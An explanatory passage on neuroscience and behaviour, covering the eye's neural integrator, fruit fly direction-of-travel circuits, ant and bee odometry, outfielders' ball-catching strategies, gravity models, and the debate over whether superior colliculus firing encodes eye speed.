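The eye's integrator easily meets the first condition. Moschovakis describes the firing rate of cells that carry eye position in the interstitial nucleus of Cajal, a small region of the midbrain, as the sum of a baseline rate, a term proportional to the eye's vertical position, and a term proportional to its velocity. For one group of these cells in monkeys, the average baseline was 79 spikes per second, with about 2.6 more for each degree from the centre in a cell's preferred direction. Holding the eye 5 degrees in that direction would therefore raise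 the cell's rate to about 92.

Evidence that the brain uses a quantity comes from damaging or silencing cells. Early experiments destroyed tissue with an electric current, which also cut fibres passing through. Later ones used chemicals that kill or temporarily silence the cells but spare those fibres. When researchers used this method on the interstitial nucleus in cats, the eyes still made vertical saccades but then slid back with a time constant of about 0.4 seconds. At that rate, an eye turned 5 degrees would be at 1.8 degrees after 0.4 seconds and at 0.4 degrees after one second. In monkeys, silencing the nucleus on one side impaired the ability to hold vertical eye positions but not horizontal ones. Damage to the nucleus prepositus hypoglossi mainly affected horizontal holding.

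We would expect these errors if the brain had lost its sum of past velocities but kept the commands that move the eye. Moschovakis notes that the cat's eye alone would return with a time constant of only 0.06 seconds, so some ability to hold the eye in place survived the damage. Other regions evidently help, including the vestibular nuclei and perhaps the cerebellum.

An experiment with zebrafish tested the memory more directly. Researchers used light to silence integrator cells briefly, and the eyes shifted towards the centre. The eyes stayed shifted after the light went off, just as the water level in a bucket stays lower after someone scoops out a cupful.

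Feedback is the most likely explanation of how the cells remember. If their activity would decay with a time constant of 0.1 seconds without feedback, and connections between the cells return a fraction w of that activity, the time constant becomes 0.1/(1 − w) seconds. With w = 0.995 it is 20 seconds, long enough to hold the eye almost still between saccades. If w falls to 0.985, it drops to 6.7 seconds, so the connections have to be finely adjusted. *The performance of mind* describes evidence that the integrator relies on such recurrent connections, and that a type of slow synapse helps by prolonging the currents.

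### Boxes and neurons

Engineers draw systems like this as block diagrams, with a box for each operation and arrows for the signals. In a 1971 chapter on models of the eye-movement system, Robinson warned that the boxes need not match separate parts of the brain. Later evidence partly supports this warning.

Some of the boxes in the block diagram correspond to distinct brain regions. Vertical and horizontal integration depend largely on different regions. Goldfish also have an integrator that stores the relative velocity of the head and the visual surroundings. *Eye position and eye velocity integrators reside in separate brainstem nuclei* reports that this velocity integrator lies next to the position integrator without overlapping it, and that silencing either one with a local anaesthetic disturbs eye movements in the way its function predicts.

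Individual neurons fit the diagram much less well. Robinson's *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements* describes artificial networks that learned to integrate head velocity. Their units all carried both velocity and position, in varying proportions, and closely resembled cells recorded in the brain. The usual diagram has one box for the integral and a separate path for velocity, while a rival diagram produces exactly the same output with a feedback loop. Robinson's network had both kinds of pathway, so it might be pointless to ask which diagram was correct. Robinson writes that for anyone interested in real neurons, block diagrams "are not only useless but can be misleading".

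Later cells can use position on its own even when earlier cells mix it with velocity. Suppose one cell adds 2 spikes per second for each degree of position and 0.5 for each degree per second of velocity, while another adds 3 and 0.1. Subtracting a fifth of the first cell's signal from the second leaves 2.6 spikes per second for each degree of position and nothing for velocity. A single neuron can do this with one excitatory and one inhibitory connection. Position can therefore be recovered from the two cells together, although neither signals it separately from velocity. This is a reason to think Chalmers was right to worry about requiring a separate region for every number.

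At the time, Robinson saw no way to test how such a network works cell by cell, and feared that neuroscientists might have to settle for describing what groups of cells do. Researchers can now do more than this in some small brains.

### A fly that adds arrows

A flying insect often travels in a different direction from the one it faces, for example when wind pushes it sideways. In 2022 Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon reported that the fruit fly's brain has a signal for the direction of travel, separate from its known signal for the direction the fly is facing. They recorded the relevant cells while holding flies in place and moving dots around them to simulate travel in different directions.

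The fly obtains this signal by adding vectors, which are quantities with a length and a direction. A wave of activity across a row of cells represents each vector. The position of the wave's peak gives the vector's direction, and the wave's height gives its length. To combine two waves, each cell simply adds its own inputs. The result is another wave of the same kind, and the position of its peak gives the exact direction of the vectors' sum.

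The circuit uses four arrows, which point diagonally forwards and backwards on either side of the fly's heading. Suppose the forward-right arrow has length 3, the forward-left arrow has length 1, and the two backward arrows contribute nothing. A cell that represents the angle θ to the right of the heading then has activity 3 cos(θ − 45°) + cos(θ + 45°). This equals 3.16 cos(θ − 26.6°), so the fly is travelling about 27 degrees to the right of where it is facing. No cell has to compute the square root or inverse tangent that a physicist would use to find that angle.

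The vector sum also predicts that weakening the forward arrows, for example, would swing the result towards the rear. When Lyu, Abbott and Maimon altered the activity of the cells that supply the arrows, the direction signal changed broadly as the sum predicts. The fly's wiring also supports this account, because the connections between the cells are offset by about the angles the calculation requires. In the same year, Rachel Wilson's laboratory independently described a similar transformation in this part of the fly's brain.

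This is unusually direct evidence that a circuit computes with a quantity from a textbook. The waves carry information about direction and speed, the next cells add them, and interfering with them makes the result wrong. The four diagonal axes come from the way the cells connect, not just from the researchers' choice. It is less clear what the fly does with its direction of travel. It could find its way back to a place it had left by adding up its movements over time, but that would require another integrator.

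## Which quantity does an animal use when several would serve?

An animal that gets home by adding up its movements needs some measure of how far it has gone. It cannot measure distance directly, but a longer walk usually takes more steps, time and energy, and more ground moves past the animal's eyes. Each of these is a proxy for distance, meaning that it normally increases with distance and can be used in its place. As long as they all rise together, an animal that relies on any one of them will get home, and an observer will say that it "knows the distance".

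To find out which quantity an animal uses, experimenters have to make the candidates vary independently. If they lengthen an animal's steps, for example, the same number of steps will cover more ground, and an animal that relies on the number of steps will walk too far. Similarly, a ripe green apple can be used to test whether an animal responds to colour or ripeness.

### Ants on stilts

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for food on flat Saharan ground with hardly any landmarks. It takes a winding route out and then walks straight back to its nest. On the way out, it combines the direction and length of each stretch into a running estimate of where the nest lies, a process called path integration. It gets the directions from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and the lengths from an "odometer" whose workings were long unknown.

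Ants judge distance accurately whatever load they carry, so they can't be measuring energy. They can also do it in complete darkness, so they don't need to see the ground move. One scientist suggested in 1904 that they use their steps, but nobody tested the idea until Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf changed the length of ants' legs (*The Ant Odometer*, 2006).

The researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. They caught the ants at the feeder, glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts, and cut others' legs down to stumps. Each ant then walked home with a piece of food in a parallel channel. A homing ant walks steadily until it has gone far enough, then makes a U-turn and paces back and forth searching for the nest, so its turns show where it expects the nest to be. The table gives the median distances for 25 ants in each group, and the average strides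 of other ants that the researchers filmed.

| Legs | Stride | Search point when only the walk home was on altered legs | Search point when both walks were on altered legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m (unaltered) | – |
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The last column shows results for the same ants on a later day, after they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. This time they stopped in about the right place, so the stilts had not simply made them run too far.

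Elapsed time can't explain the results either. Normal ants walked at 0.31 metres per second and took about 32 seconds to cover 10 metres. Ants on stilts were slightly slower, at 0.29 metres per second, so one that walked home for the same time would have stopped after 9.4 metres.

The step hypothesis correctly predicts the direction of both errors, but the size of only one. Ten metres is about 770 normal strides. The same number of strides would take an ant about 6.6 metres on stumps, which is fairly close to the distance the ants walked, but only 11.4 metres on stilts. Ants take longer strides when they walk faster, and Wittlinger and colleagues raised the stilts prediction to 14.25 metres by assuming a speed of 0.48 metres per second. A few ants on stilts came close to that speed, but the average was much lower, so part of the overshoot remains unexplained.

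The ants probably don't count, and the experiment didn't show whether they sense each step or add up the commands that move their legs. A follow-up, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), describes a mechanism that, unlike a plain step counter, takes account of stride length and walking speed. Later work also found a larger role for vision than the 2006 experiment suggested. According to *Two distance memories in desert ants*, the ants have a second odometer that adds up the movement of the ground across their eyes.

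### Bees in a tunnel

Honeybees rely much more on vision. A bee that has found a good patch of flowers performs a waggle dance at the hive, in which a longer waggle signals a longer flight. *Honeybee Odometry* explains that the evidence favours image motion as the bees' measure of distance, at least for flights of up to a few hundred metres. For instance, bees that fly close to the ground signal a much larger distance than bees that fly the same distance higher up. Before this evidence, researchers thought that bees measured distance by the energy they used.

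When a bee flies at speed v past a surface at distance h, the part of the surface directly beside it moves across its view at v/h radians per second. Over a flight of length d, the total image motion is d/h radians, whatever the speed. Flying 6 metres through a tunnel with walls 10 centimetres away therefore produces 60 radians of image motion, the same as flying 180 metres past surfaces 3 metres away.

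Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in 2000 by training bees to fly to a feeder inside a narrow tunnel with patterned walls. After flying about 6 metres, the bees danced as if they had flown roughly 200 metres outdoors. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* describes how the researchers converted the dances into metres by also timing dances for outdoor feeders at known distances. When they replaced the pattern with stripes running along the tunnel, which hardly seem to move as a bee flies past, the bees signalled much smaller distances. The flight was just as long, so the change in the dance must have come from what the bees saw.

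Harald Esch and colleagues showed in 2001 that other bees act on the exaggerated distance, searching far beyond the real feeder after watching such dances. Image motion works well as a measure of distance under natural conditions, because a bee that follows the same route sees the same amount of it. But it may not be the only input. *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* reports that familiar landmarks can outweigh image motion.

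### Steps, or a distance estimated from steps?

An ant on stilts stops too late, which shows that its estimate depends on steps, but not whether the estimate stands for a number of steps or a distance. A car's odometer also works from a proxy, the turns of the wheels. If a mechanic fits wheels that are 10 per cent larger, the display will show 100 kilometres after 110, an error like the ant's. Drivers still say that the odometer measures distance, because the car multiplies the number of turns by a wheel size and displays the result as kilometres.

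Hills provide better evidence about that. A path with 45-degree slopes is about 14 metres long for every 10 metres of horizontal distance, so an ant that only added up its strides would overestimate the distance home. Yet *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* notes that the ants' path integration stays accurate when part of the journey leads over a series of hills. Path integration also has to treat the total as a length. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north is 50 metres from its nest. To head straight back and stop there, it must somehow combine the two stretches, much as the fruit fly's circuit combines arrows. This seems enough to say that the ant computes with distance, which it estimates largely from its strides.

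The case is weaker for the waggle dance. A dancer could signal a total amount of image motion, and its followers could fly until they had seen the same amount, without any bee converting it into a distance that holds in other terrain.

An experiment with a proxy can distinguish only between quantities that it varies separately. Stilts lengthen the stride, but they also change the load on the legs and how they swing, and any of these could affect the odometer. The result may also depend on which other cues are available, since an animal can use one cue in the open and another in a tunnel or on familiar ground. Even a clear result does not show where in the brain the total is or what form it takes.

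### Where the ball will land

Baseball outfielders, who defend the far part of the field, face a similar choice of quantities. A high ball may take three or four seconds to reach them. They could use its early motion to work out where it will land, then run there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that a much simpler quantity would also bring them to the right place.

Suppose that air resistance is negligible, that the ball moves horizontally at a constant speed u, and that it starts at the catcher's eye level and returns to it after T seconds. At time t its height above eye level is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the catcher is standing where the ball will come down, its horizontal distance from the catcher is u(T − t). The tangent of the elevation angle α, the angle at which the catcher looks up to see the ball, is the height divided by this distance:

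tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [u(T − t)] = gt/(2u).

The time remaining cancels out, so the tangent grows at a constant rate. For a catcher in the wrong place it speeds up or slows down. These are the values for a ball that moves at 10 metres per second and comes down 40 metres away after 4 seconds:

| Time | Tangent from the landing point | From 5 m too far back | From 5 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
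| 1 s | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 2 s | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.31 |
| 3 s | 1.47 | 0.98 | 2.94 |

The rule also works for a catcher who is running. If the catcher moves so that the tangent grows at any constant rate c, then tan α = ct. The horizontal distance to the ball is then ½gt(T − t)/(ct), or g(T − t)/(2c), which reaches zero when the ball comes down. The catcher should run backwards if the tangent's growth speeds up and forwards if it slows down. This does not require knowing g, the ball's speed or the landing point.

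In a strategy called optical acceleration cancellation, catchers adjust their running so that the ball's optical acceleration stays close to zero. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers did this. In a rival strategy, the linear optical trajectory, catchers run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line.

### Changing the ball's path in flight

For ordinary fly balls, all of these theories predict successful catches and similar running paths. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren therefore tested them with virtual balls that could move in physically impossible ways. Eight baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and chased the balls around a room about 12 metres square (Brown University, 2010). On some trials the computer changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players ran forwards or backwards as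 cancelling the optical acceleration would require.

*Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2010) presents the argument that fielders who relied on prediction would not have reacted to the ball's altered path, whereas the players adjusted at once and even caught the ball. This rules out a fielder who calculates the landing point once and then runs to it, but not one who keeps revising the calculation, since that fielder would also react. The better evidence for Chapman's rule is that it matched the way the players adjusted.

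Chapman's rule doesn't cover everything a fielder does. Fielders can often tell that a ball is out of reach and let it drop. Postma, Smith and colleagues concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (2017) that fielders don't make these judgements by cancelling optical acceleration.

### The same path from a planner

A simulated fielder makes it even harder to infer a rule from a running path. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated fielder an internal model of a ball in flight. The fielder estimated the ball's position and velocity from noisy observations, which were least reliable when it wasn't looking at the ball. At each step it planned the movements most likely to lead to a catch with the least effort, made the first one, then looked again and made a new plan.

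A simulated fielder started about 6 metres from where a ball would land after flying 15 metres in 3 seconds. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle grew at an almost constant rate, and the fielder also satisfied the linear optical trajectory and two other proposed rules about as precisely as people do. But Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, point out that the program does not measure or represent any of the angles in these rules.

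Chapman's rule is therefore open to the same objection that its supporters raised against calculated landing points. People may run *as if* they were controlling the tangent while predicting the ball's flight. Belousov and colleagues did not show that people predict, since their fielder was a program. But they showed that good planning can make the tangent grow at a constant rate, even if the fielder does not watch that rate.

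Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, found the same problem for people walking to intercept a target on the ground. They simulated a walker that followed a simple rule about the angle to the target, and another that planned with an internal model. By adjusting a few parameters, they could make either reproduce the other's average path. When they added realistic noise and a delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds, the planner still succeeded in at least three-quarters of trials, but the rule-following walker soon began to fail. They concluded that people, who intercept targets reliably, probably have some kind of internal model. But their rule-following walker had no memory, and one that averaged its last few observations might cope better with noise without predicting anything about the target.

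The two accounts differ most clearly when a fielder has to look away. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a long fly ball, ran towards the fence and caught the ball over his shoulder. The simulated fielder also turned away when it couldn't reach the ball by running backwards, and none of the proposed rules then described its path. Fielders who are looking away have no elevation angle to follow, so they must rely on something they stored earlier, though Brown University's account suggests that Mays may also have been lucky.

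### Changing gravity by ten per cent

Another way to separate the accounts is to change gravity, as Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, did in virtual reality. Chapman's rule makes no use of g, but a prediction from the ball's early motion has to. A ball of known width s that looks θ radians wide is s/θ away. If its elevation angle starts to grow at γ radians per second, it is rising at γs/θ. Something thrown upwards at speed v comes back after 2v/g, so the flight should last

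T = 2sγ/(gθ).

Suppose gravity is 10 per cent stronger than the fielder assumes. A ball that stays up for 3.5 seconds must then start upwards 10 per cent faster than usual, so the fielder will expect it to come down after 3.85 seconds.

The experiment simulated gravity at its normal strength, 10 per cent stronger and 10 per cent weaker. When gravity was stronger, the 11 people whose data the researchers analysed ran along paths that bent further from the ball, as if they thought they had more time. A simulated runner based on Chapman's rule could not reproduce these differences, even when the researchers refitted some of its parameters for each gravity. A predictive model did better, and it fitted best when its value of g was a weighted average of Earth's gravity (19 per cent) and the simulated gravity (81 per cent). People therefore seem to have picked up most of the change from what they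 saw.

Aguado and López-Moliner note that their model and a version of Chapman's rule are almost impossible to tell apart under normal gravity, as in Fink's experiment. Their own result is the stronger evidence for prediction, but it doesn't show that people have an internal value for g. They lean towards treating prior assumptions about gravity as a description of limits on performance rather than as something the visual system represents.

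### Catching without weight

In a 2001 paper, *Does the brain model Newton's laws?*, Joseph McIntyre and colleagues had made a stronger claim, that the brain contains a model of Earth's gravity. They inferred this from how astronauts in orbit tried to catch a ball that came down towards them at constant speed. The astronauts moved too early, as if the ball would speed up on the way, and still hadn't fully adapted after about two weeks. A ball that starts 1.5 metres above the hand at 2 metres per second takes 0.75 seconds to arrive in weightlessness but only 0.39 seconds on Earth, though the astronauts' errors were smaller than that difference.

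In *Intercepting free falling objects: Better use Occam's razor than internalize Newton's law* (2007), Robin Baurès and colleagues argued that a simpler explanation was enough. They proposed that people time a catch by watching the ball and continuously updating their movements until it arrives, which doesn't require predicting how gravity will affect the ball.

Myrka Zago, McIntyre and colleagues replied in 2008 that this ignores the delay between seeing the ball and moving the hands in response. If the delay is 200 milliseconds, gravity makes a falling ball travel about 20 centimetres further in that time than it would at constant speed. If the ball is moving at 6 metres per second, a catcher who did not allow for this would be about 33 milliseconds late. *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans* adds that people can judge constant speeds well and have no such trouble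 with targets that move horizontally. If the astronauts had relied entirely on what they saw, practice should have corrected their timing.

The reply seems right that people make some allowance for gravity, but this could be a habit, learned on Earth, of moving a little early for anything that comes from above. Such a habit would produce the same mistakes in orbit without any stored value for gravity.

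Other experiments are harder to explain by a fixed habit. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* reports that people in virtual reality can adapt to arbitrary gravities within a few trials, although they still perform better with Earth's. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* describes a test on an aircraft flying in arcs, which makes the people on board weightless for short periods. They expected targets moving down to slow down and targets moving up to speed up, as if gravity had reversed. This is probably because each weightless period follows one of extra-strong gravity, and sensors in the inner ear react when the extra gravity suddenly stops. A habit of moving early for descending objects would not reverse like this. The expectation seems to depend on a changeable internal signal about gravity, so this result comes closer to showing an internal variable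 than the astronauts' errors alone do.

### The test for a controlled variable

Perceptual control theory, which the engineer William Powers developed, offers a more general method. According to the theory, behaviour keeps a perception close to a desired value, as cruise control keeps a car close to the chosen speed. *Control blindness* gives the example of someone who turns the hot tap whenever the shower feels too cold.

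An observer can look for the controlled variable by guessing what it is, disturbing it, and seeing whether the person's actions cancel the disturbance. If they don't, the observer has to guess again, as *To Mix or Not To Mix* explains. *Living Control Systems* applies the idea to the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer stretches the thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts to undo the stretch, which makes the leg kick.

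Suppose a crosswind would push a car 2 metres sideways if the driver did nothing, but the car moves only 10 centimetres. The driver's steering has cancelled 95 per cent of the disturbance. The angle of the steering wheel has changed a great deal, so the driver is using the wheel but not trying to keep it at one angle. In Marken and Shaffer's experiment, people likewise moved the mouse irregularly to keep the cursor on its ellipse.

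The driver might be keeping a fixed distance from the left-hand line, from the right-hand line, or from the middle of the lane. In a lane of constant width, keeping any one of these distances fixed keeps the others fixed too. To find out which one the driver uses, someone would have to move one of the lines, which would be another proxy experiment.

Fink's altered fly balls amount to a test of this kind, since the change disturbed the steady growth of the tangent and the players' running restored it. But Belousov's simulated fielder also kept the growth steady, at least for ordinary balls, while controlling something else. And a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push without perceiving or controlling anything. The test therefore also has to block perception, because a driver who can't see the road will stop correcting for the wind, while a marble will roll back even in the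 dark.

Hiding the ball would be similarly useful in the outfield, because a fielder who could only follow the elevation angle would have nothing left to follow. Aguado and López-Moliner hid a virtual ball for the last tenth of its flight, about 350 milliseconds, and asked people to press a button when it came back to eye height. On average, they responded about 50 milliseconds late. Something in them must have stood in for the remaining time while the ball was hidden, though it could have been a simple countdown that began when the ball disappeared.

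## Does a nerve cell that follows a quantity encode it?

A button press at about the right moment shows that something in the person kept track of the hidden ball, but not which cells did it or how. To find out, neuroscientists record from single neurons while an animal looks, reaches or chooses. They count a cell's spikes, measure some feature of the stimulus or the movement, and look for a relationship between the two. If a cell fires faster whenever the eye moves faster, they will probably report that it "encodes" eye speed.

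### What "encodes" means in a recording study

In its weakest sense, "encode" means only that the cell's firing correlated with the quantity under the conditions of the experiment. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, calls this a "contextual correlation" and accepts it as a plain description. He objects when researchers go on to say, as they often do, that the rest of the brain reads or decodes the spikes. Experimenters can treat a burst of spikes as a sign of what was on the screen because they know what was there, but the animal has no independent view of the stimulus to compare with its spikes. Nothing in the brain turns spikes back into degrees per second either, which is what decoding would literally mean.

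The heart has spiking cells too, and they fire faster when someone runs faster. Schultz and Gava, who criticised Brette, agreed that it would be wrong to say these cells encode running speed, because that would not be a reasonable analysis of a code. Brette replied that they still had to define a reasonable one. The obvious objection to calling this encoding is that the heart cells carry information about running speed, but the body doesn't use it to set the pace of the legs. The word "encodes" causes trouble because people use it both for carrying information and for computing with it.

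The psychologist C. R. Gallistel defends the stronger use. Suppose an animal wants to travel due east, at 90 degrees on the compass, and the sun is at 135 degrees. It should head 45 degrees to the left of the sun. Gallistel argues that the animal's brain must subtract one angle from the other, and must therefore encode both. Brette thinks this argument attributes the observer's way of solving the problem to the animal. As with rocks and planets, a computer model of a neuron doesn't show that the neuron itself computes. In *Brains as computers*, Brette points out that programmers simulate a neuron's voltage in many small steps, but the real voltage doesn't change by carrying out those steps.

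Brette also worries that a code needs a reader who already knows what it stands for, which would put another mind inside the brain. This worry seems less serious. The throttle circuit in a car's cruise control responds to its input in a way that keeps the speed steady, without knowing that the input stands for speed. Researchers can keep the word "encodes" if they show that later cells use the signal in a comparable way.

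### Counting spikes in the superior colliculus

Researchers still disagree about whether nerve cell firing correlates dependably with eye speed at all. The disagreement is mainly about the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain that corresponds to the frog's optic tectum. Its deeper layers contain a map of eye movements. Cells at the front fire most for small saccades and cells at the back for large ones, while a cell's position from side to side corresponds to the saccade's direction. Researchers broadly agree that the location of the active cells specifies where the eyes will go, but disagree about whether the cells' firing rate specifies how fast the eyes will move.

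Van Opstal (2023), in *Neural encoding of instantaneous kinematics of eye-head gaze shifts*, argues that a nerve cell that follows a quantity does encode it. In his model, every spike turns the gaze by a small amount that depends only on the cell's place in the map, so at a given place the number of spikes sets the size of the movement and their rate sets its speed. If each spike at one place turns the gaze by 0.01 degrees, a thousand spikes will turn it by 10 degrees, at an average of 200 degrees per second if they arrive within 50 milliseconds and 100 degrees per second if they take twice as long. Further back in the map, where each spike might turn the gaze by 0.04 degrees, the same thousand spikes would turn it by 40 degrees.

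Earlier recordings fit this scheme. Goossens and van Opstal (2012), in *Optimal Control of Saccades by Spatial-Temporal Activity Patterns*, found that cells fired about 18 spikes on average for their preferred saccade, wherever they were in the map. Firing rates were nearly twice as high in cells for small saccades as in cells for large ones. This difference would help explain why large saccades last longer and why their speed levels off as they get larger.

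Van Opstal's newer experiment separated the speed of a gaze shift from its size. Two monkeys, whose heads were free to turn, shifted their gaze to brief targets while he recorded from 43 cells. When the eyes started turned away from the target, they had room to make most of the movement, and the gaze moved fast. When they started turned towards it, the heavier head had to contribute more, and the peak speed could fall by more than half for a gaze shift of the same size.

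Eight cells had enough closely matched movements to compare. Their peak firing rate nearly tripled, from 210 to 610 spikes per second, across a range of 850 degrees per second in peak speed. The number of spikes varied less, rising from 20 to 30.

Van Opstal also compared the rise and fall of a cell's firing with that of gaze speed during single movements. For the 20 best-recorded cells, the most common correlation was 0.87. Any two curves with a single hump will correlate to some extent, so he then paired each burst with the speed curve of a different movement. The most common correlation dropped to 0.57, which reduced the variance explained from about 75 per cent to about 30.

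### Different bursts at the same speed

Zhang, Malevich and colleagues (2022), in *Superior colliculus saccade motor bursts do not dictate movement kinematics*, had already reported evidence against such a close link. They compared 136 cells that preferred either upward or downward saccades, matching the two groups for depth in the colliculus. In the 50 milliseconds before the eye moved, the upward cells averaged 99 spikes per second and the downward cells 121. Yet upward and downward saccades of the same size had much the same speed throughout.

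This rules out the simple rule that a given firing rate produces the same speed in every direction. But the two groups are different cells with different connections. If each spike from an upward cell had 22 per cent more effect, that would make up for the difference in firing, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that later stages may compensate. Their 50-millisecond measurement also mostly covers the build-up to the saccade, and only its last 20 milliseconds fall within the period that van Opstal analyses.

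Their other experiment avoids the problem of different directions by using the same cells for the same movement. Monkeys looked either at a visible spot or at the place where they remembered one. Saccades to remembered places are slower, so the bursts should be weaker under the model. Of 114 cells, 27 fired more strongly during the slower saccades. Of three cells recorded at the same time in one session, one fired less, one hardly changed, and one fired much more. Across all the cells, the change in firing did not correlate with the change in speed.

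Van Opstal replies that the cells varied so much, and the speeds so little, that a correlation would have been hard to detect. He also points out that his model adds up spikes from the whole population and doesn't require each cell to follow the speed. The other 87 cells did not fire more during slow saccades, and some fell almost silent, so the total could still have gone down. In defending the model this way, he gives up the claim that one can read the eye's speed from any cell in the map.

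### Which spikes, and which monkeys?

Goffart thinks van Opstal's method helped to create the resemblance between firing and speed. Many collicular cells start firing well before a saccade and continue after it, but van Opstal analysed only the spikes from 20 milliseconds before the gaze moved to 20 milliseconds before it stopped. Cutting off both ends of a long burst can leave a hump, which is also the shape of a speed curve. Goffart also suspects that the choice of example cells made the resemblance look more typical than it is.

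He also objects to the smoothing. To get a continuous firing rate, van Opstal replaced each spike with a narrow bell curve and added the curves together. But a receiving neuron gets separate spikes, and its response depends on how many arrive at nearly the same time from many cells. A smooth curve drawn from one cell's spikes may therefore be a poor guide to their effect.

Van Opstal had found that including the earlier and later spikes made little difference to the smoothed rate, and that another method of smoothing gave lower but still substantial correlations. The hump is in both the real and the shuffled data, and comparing the two shows that it accounts for a good part of the match but not all of it. Some of the rest may arise only because longer movements have longer bursts. The full results give some support to Goffart's suspicion about examples. The correlation was above 0.71 in only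 48 per cent of the movements, and in four of the 20 cells it was that high in fewer than a tenth of movements.

Goffart objects to the pooling of animals in a study of the cerebellum. In 2015 Herzfeld and colleagues reported that the combined activity of Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellum, followed eye speed. For saccades of 10 degrees, the activity changed by about 2,450 spikes per second when the peak speed was 650 degrees per second, by 1,500 at 525, and by 750 at 400. But the average over all saccades of that size was only about 950. Goffart calculates that this average would result if the fastest saccades made up 5 per cent of the total, the middle group 15 per cent and the slowest 80 per cent. He thinks the fastest may have come from a single monkey. If that monkey also happened to have more active cells, pooling the animals would produce a correlation between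 activity and speed even if the two were unrelated within each animal.

Goffart inferred this from published graphs, and analysing each monkey separately would show whether it is correct. The objection could affect van Opstal's figures for the eight cells, which combine responses from different cells, but not his comparisons within single movements.

### What no single cell carries

The colliculus acts on the eye muscles through burst neurons in the brainstem. If firing in the colliculus rises and falls with eye speed, it would be puzzling if firing in the burst neurons did not. Goffart cites recordings by David Sparks and colleagues in which these neurons fired at a nearly constant rate during a saccade, "like a clock". Goossens and van Opstal, however, write that there is compelling evidence that the firing rate of such neurons does encode eye velocity, so the two sides disagree about the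 recordings themselves. Cells with constant rates could also produce a changing total if they started and stopped at different times. If each cell fires at 500 spikes per second, the total rises from 2,000 to 5,000 spikes per second when the number of active cells rises from four to ten.

Goffart also gives a more general reason not to expect the speed curve in the firing of cells far from the muscles. In the example, an eye movement has eight steps, and a motor neuron produces each step with one spike. The spikes are labelled with the letters of the name CLOTAIRE. The motor neuron fires only when three input spikes arrive together, and these can come from different cells each time. One input cell might help to produce C, T and R, and another L and I. The whole name appears at the muscle, but not in the firing of any one input cell. Different sets of input patterns could also produce the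 same name, so identical saccades could follow different patterns of firing.

The argument shows that a quantity measured at the muscle need not appear in any single upstream cell, though it might still be present in the cells taken together. Suppose the eye's speed at four successive moments is 1, 3, 4 and 2, in hundreds of degrees per second. Three input cells fire as follows, and the connection from cell C is twice as strong as each of the others.

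| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A + B + 2C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

None of the three cells follows the speed, but a cell that receives input from all of them gets it exactly. Goffart himself quotes Sparks's view that the accuracy of a saccade comes from adding up the contributions of many neurons, not from a few finely tuned ones.

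A weighted sum can also be too easy to find. If 50 cells all fire in different patterns and speed is measured at 40 moments, some set of weights will nearly always fit the speed curve perfectly. Another set would fit 40 unrelated numbers, such as daily share prices, just as well. Brette makes a related objection to replacing single cells with populations, which is that the experimenter is still the one who notices the relationship. A convincing sum has to use the same weights from one movement to the next, and preferably the weights should match real connections, as they do in the fruit fly's circuit for its direction of travel.

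Van Opstal's model meets part of this standard. A cell's place in the map fixes its weight, and the brainstem part of the eye-movement model has only two adjustable numbers, a delay and a gain. When he and Goossens fed recorded spikes into it, it produced saccades with realistic paths and speeds. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* (Alizadeh and Van Opstal, 2022) later replaced the recorded cells with simulated ones, whose summed spikes moved a simulated eye and head realistically. These simulations show that such a sum would work, but not that a monkey's brainstem computes it.

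### Silencing part of the map

Experiments that change the activity give better evidence of whether the brain uses it. *Orienting gaze toward a visual target* (Goffart, 2024) describes one in which researchers injected the local anaesthetic lidocaine into a small part of the colliculus. Saccades of the size and direction for which those cells fire most became much slower and lasted longer, but still ended in about the right place. Goffart accepts this as evidence that collicular activity affects eye speed.

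The result seems hard to explain with a model in which spikes add up to the size of the movement, because silent cells contribute nothing. Goossens and van Opstal therefore added a mechanism that stops the saccade once the total reaches a fixed number. If that number is a thousand spikes and the injection halves the firing rate, the remaining cells need 100 milliseconds instead of 50 to reach it, so the eye moves at half the speed and covers the same distance. In a rival explanation, the brain keeps comparing the movement made so far with the intended movement, and stops the eye when they match. A weaker drive would then slow the eye without changing where it stops, even if no cell's firing specified the speed from moment to moment.

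An experiment by Peel and colleagues is harder for the model to explain. They cooled the frontal eye fields, a cortical area that sends signals to the colliculus, and collicular cells then fired fewer spikes for saccades of the same size. Goffart says that this happened even when the target was visible, and that it refutes the idea that spike counts encode size. Van Opstal says that it happened only for remembered targets, and that other circuits may have increased each spike's effect on the movement. That is possible, but if a spike's effect can change, the number of spikes alone no longer gives the size of the movement.

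### Hand direction or muscle commands?

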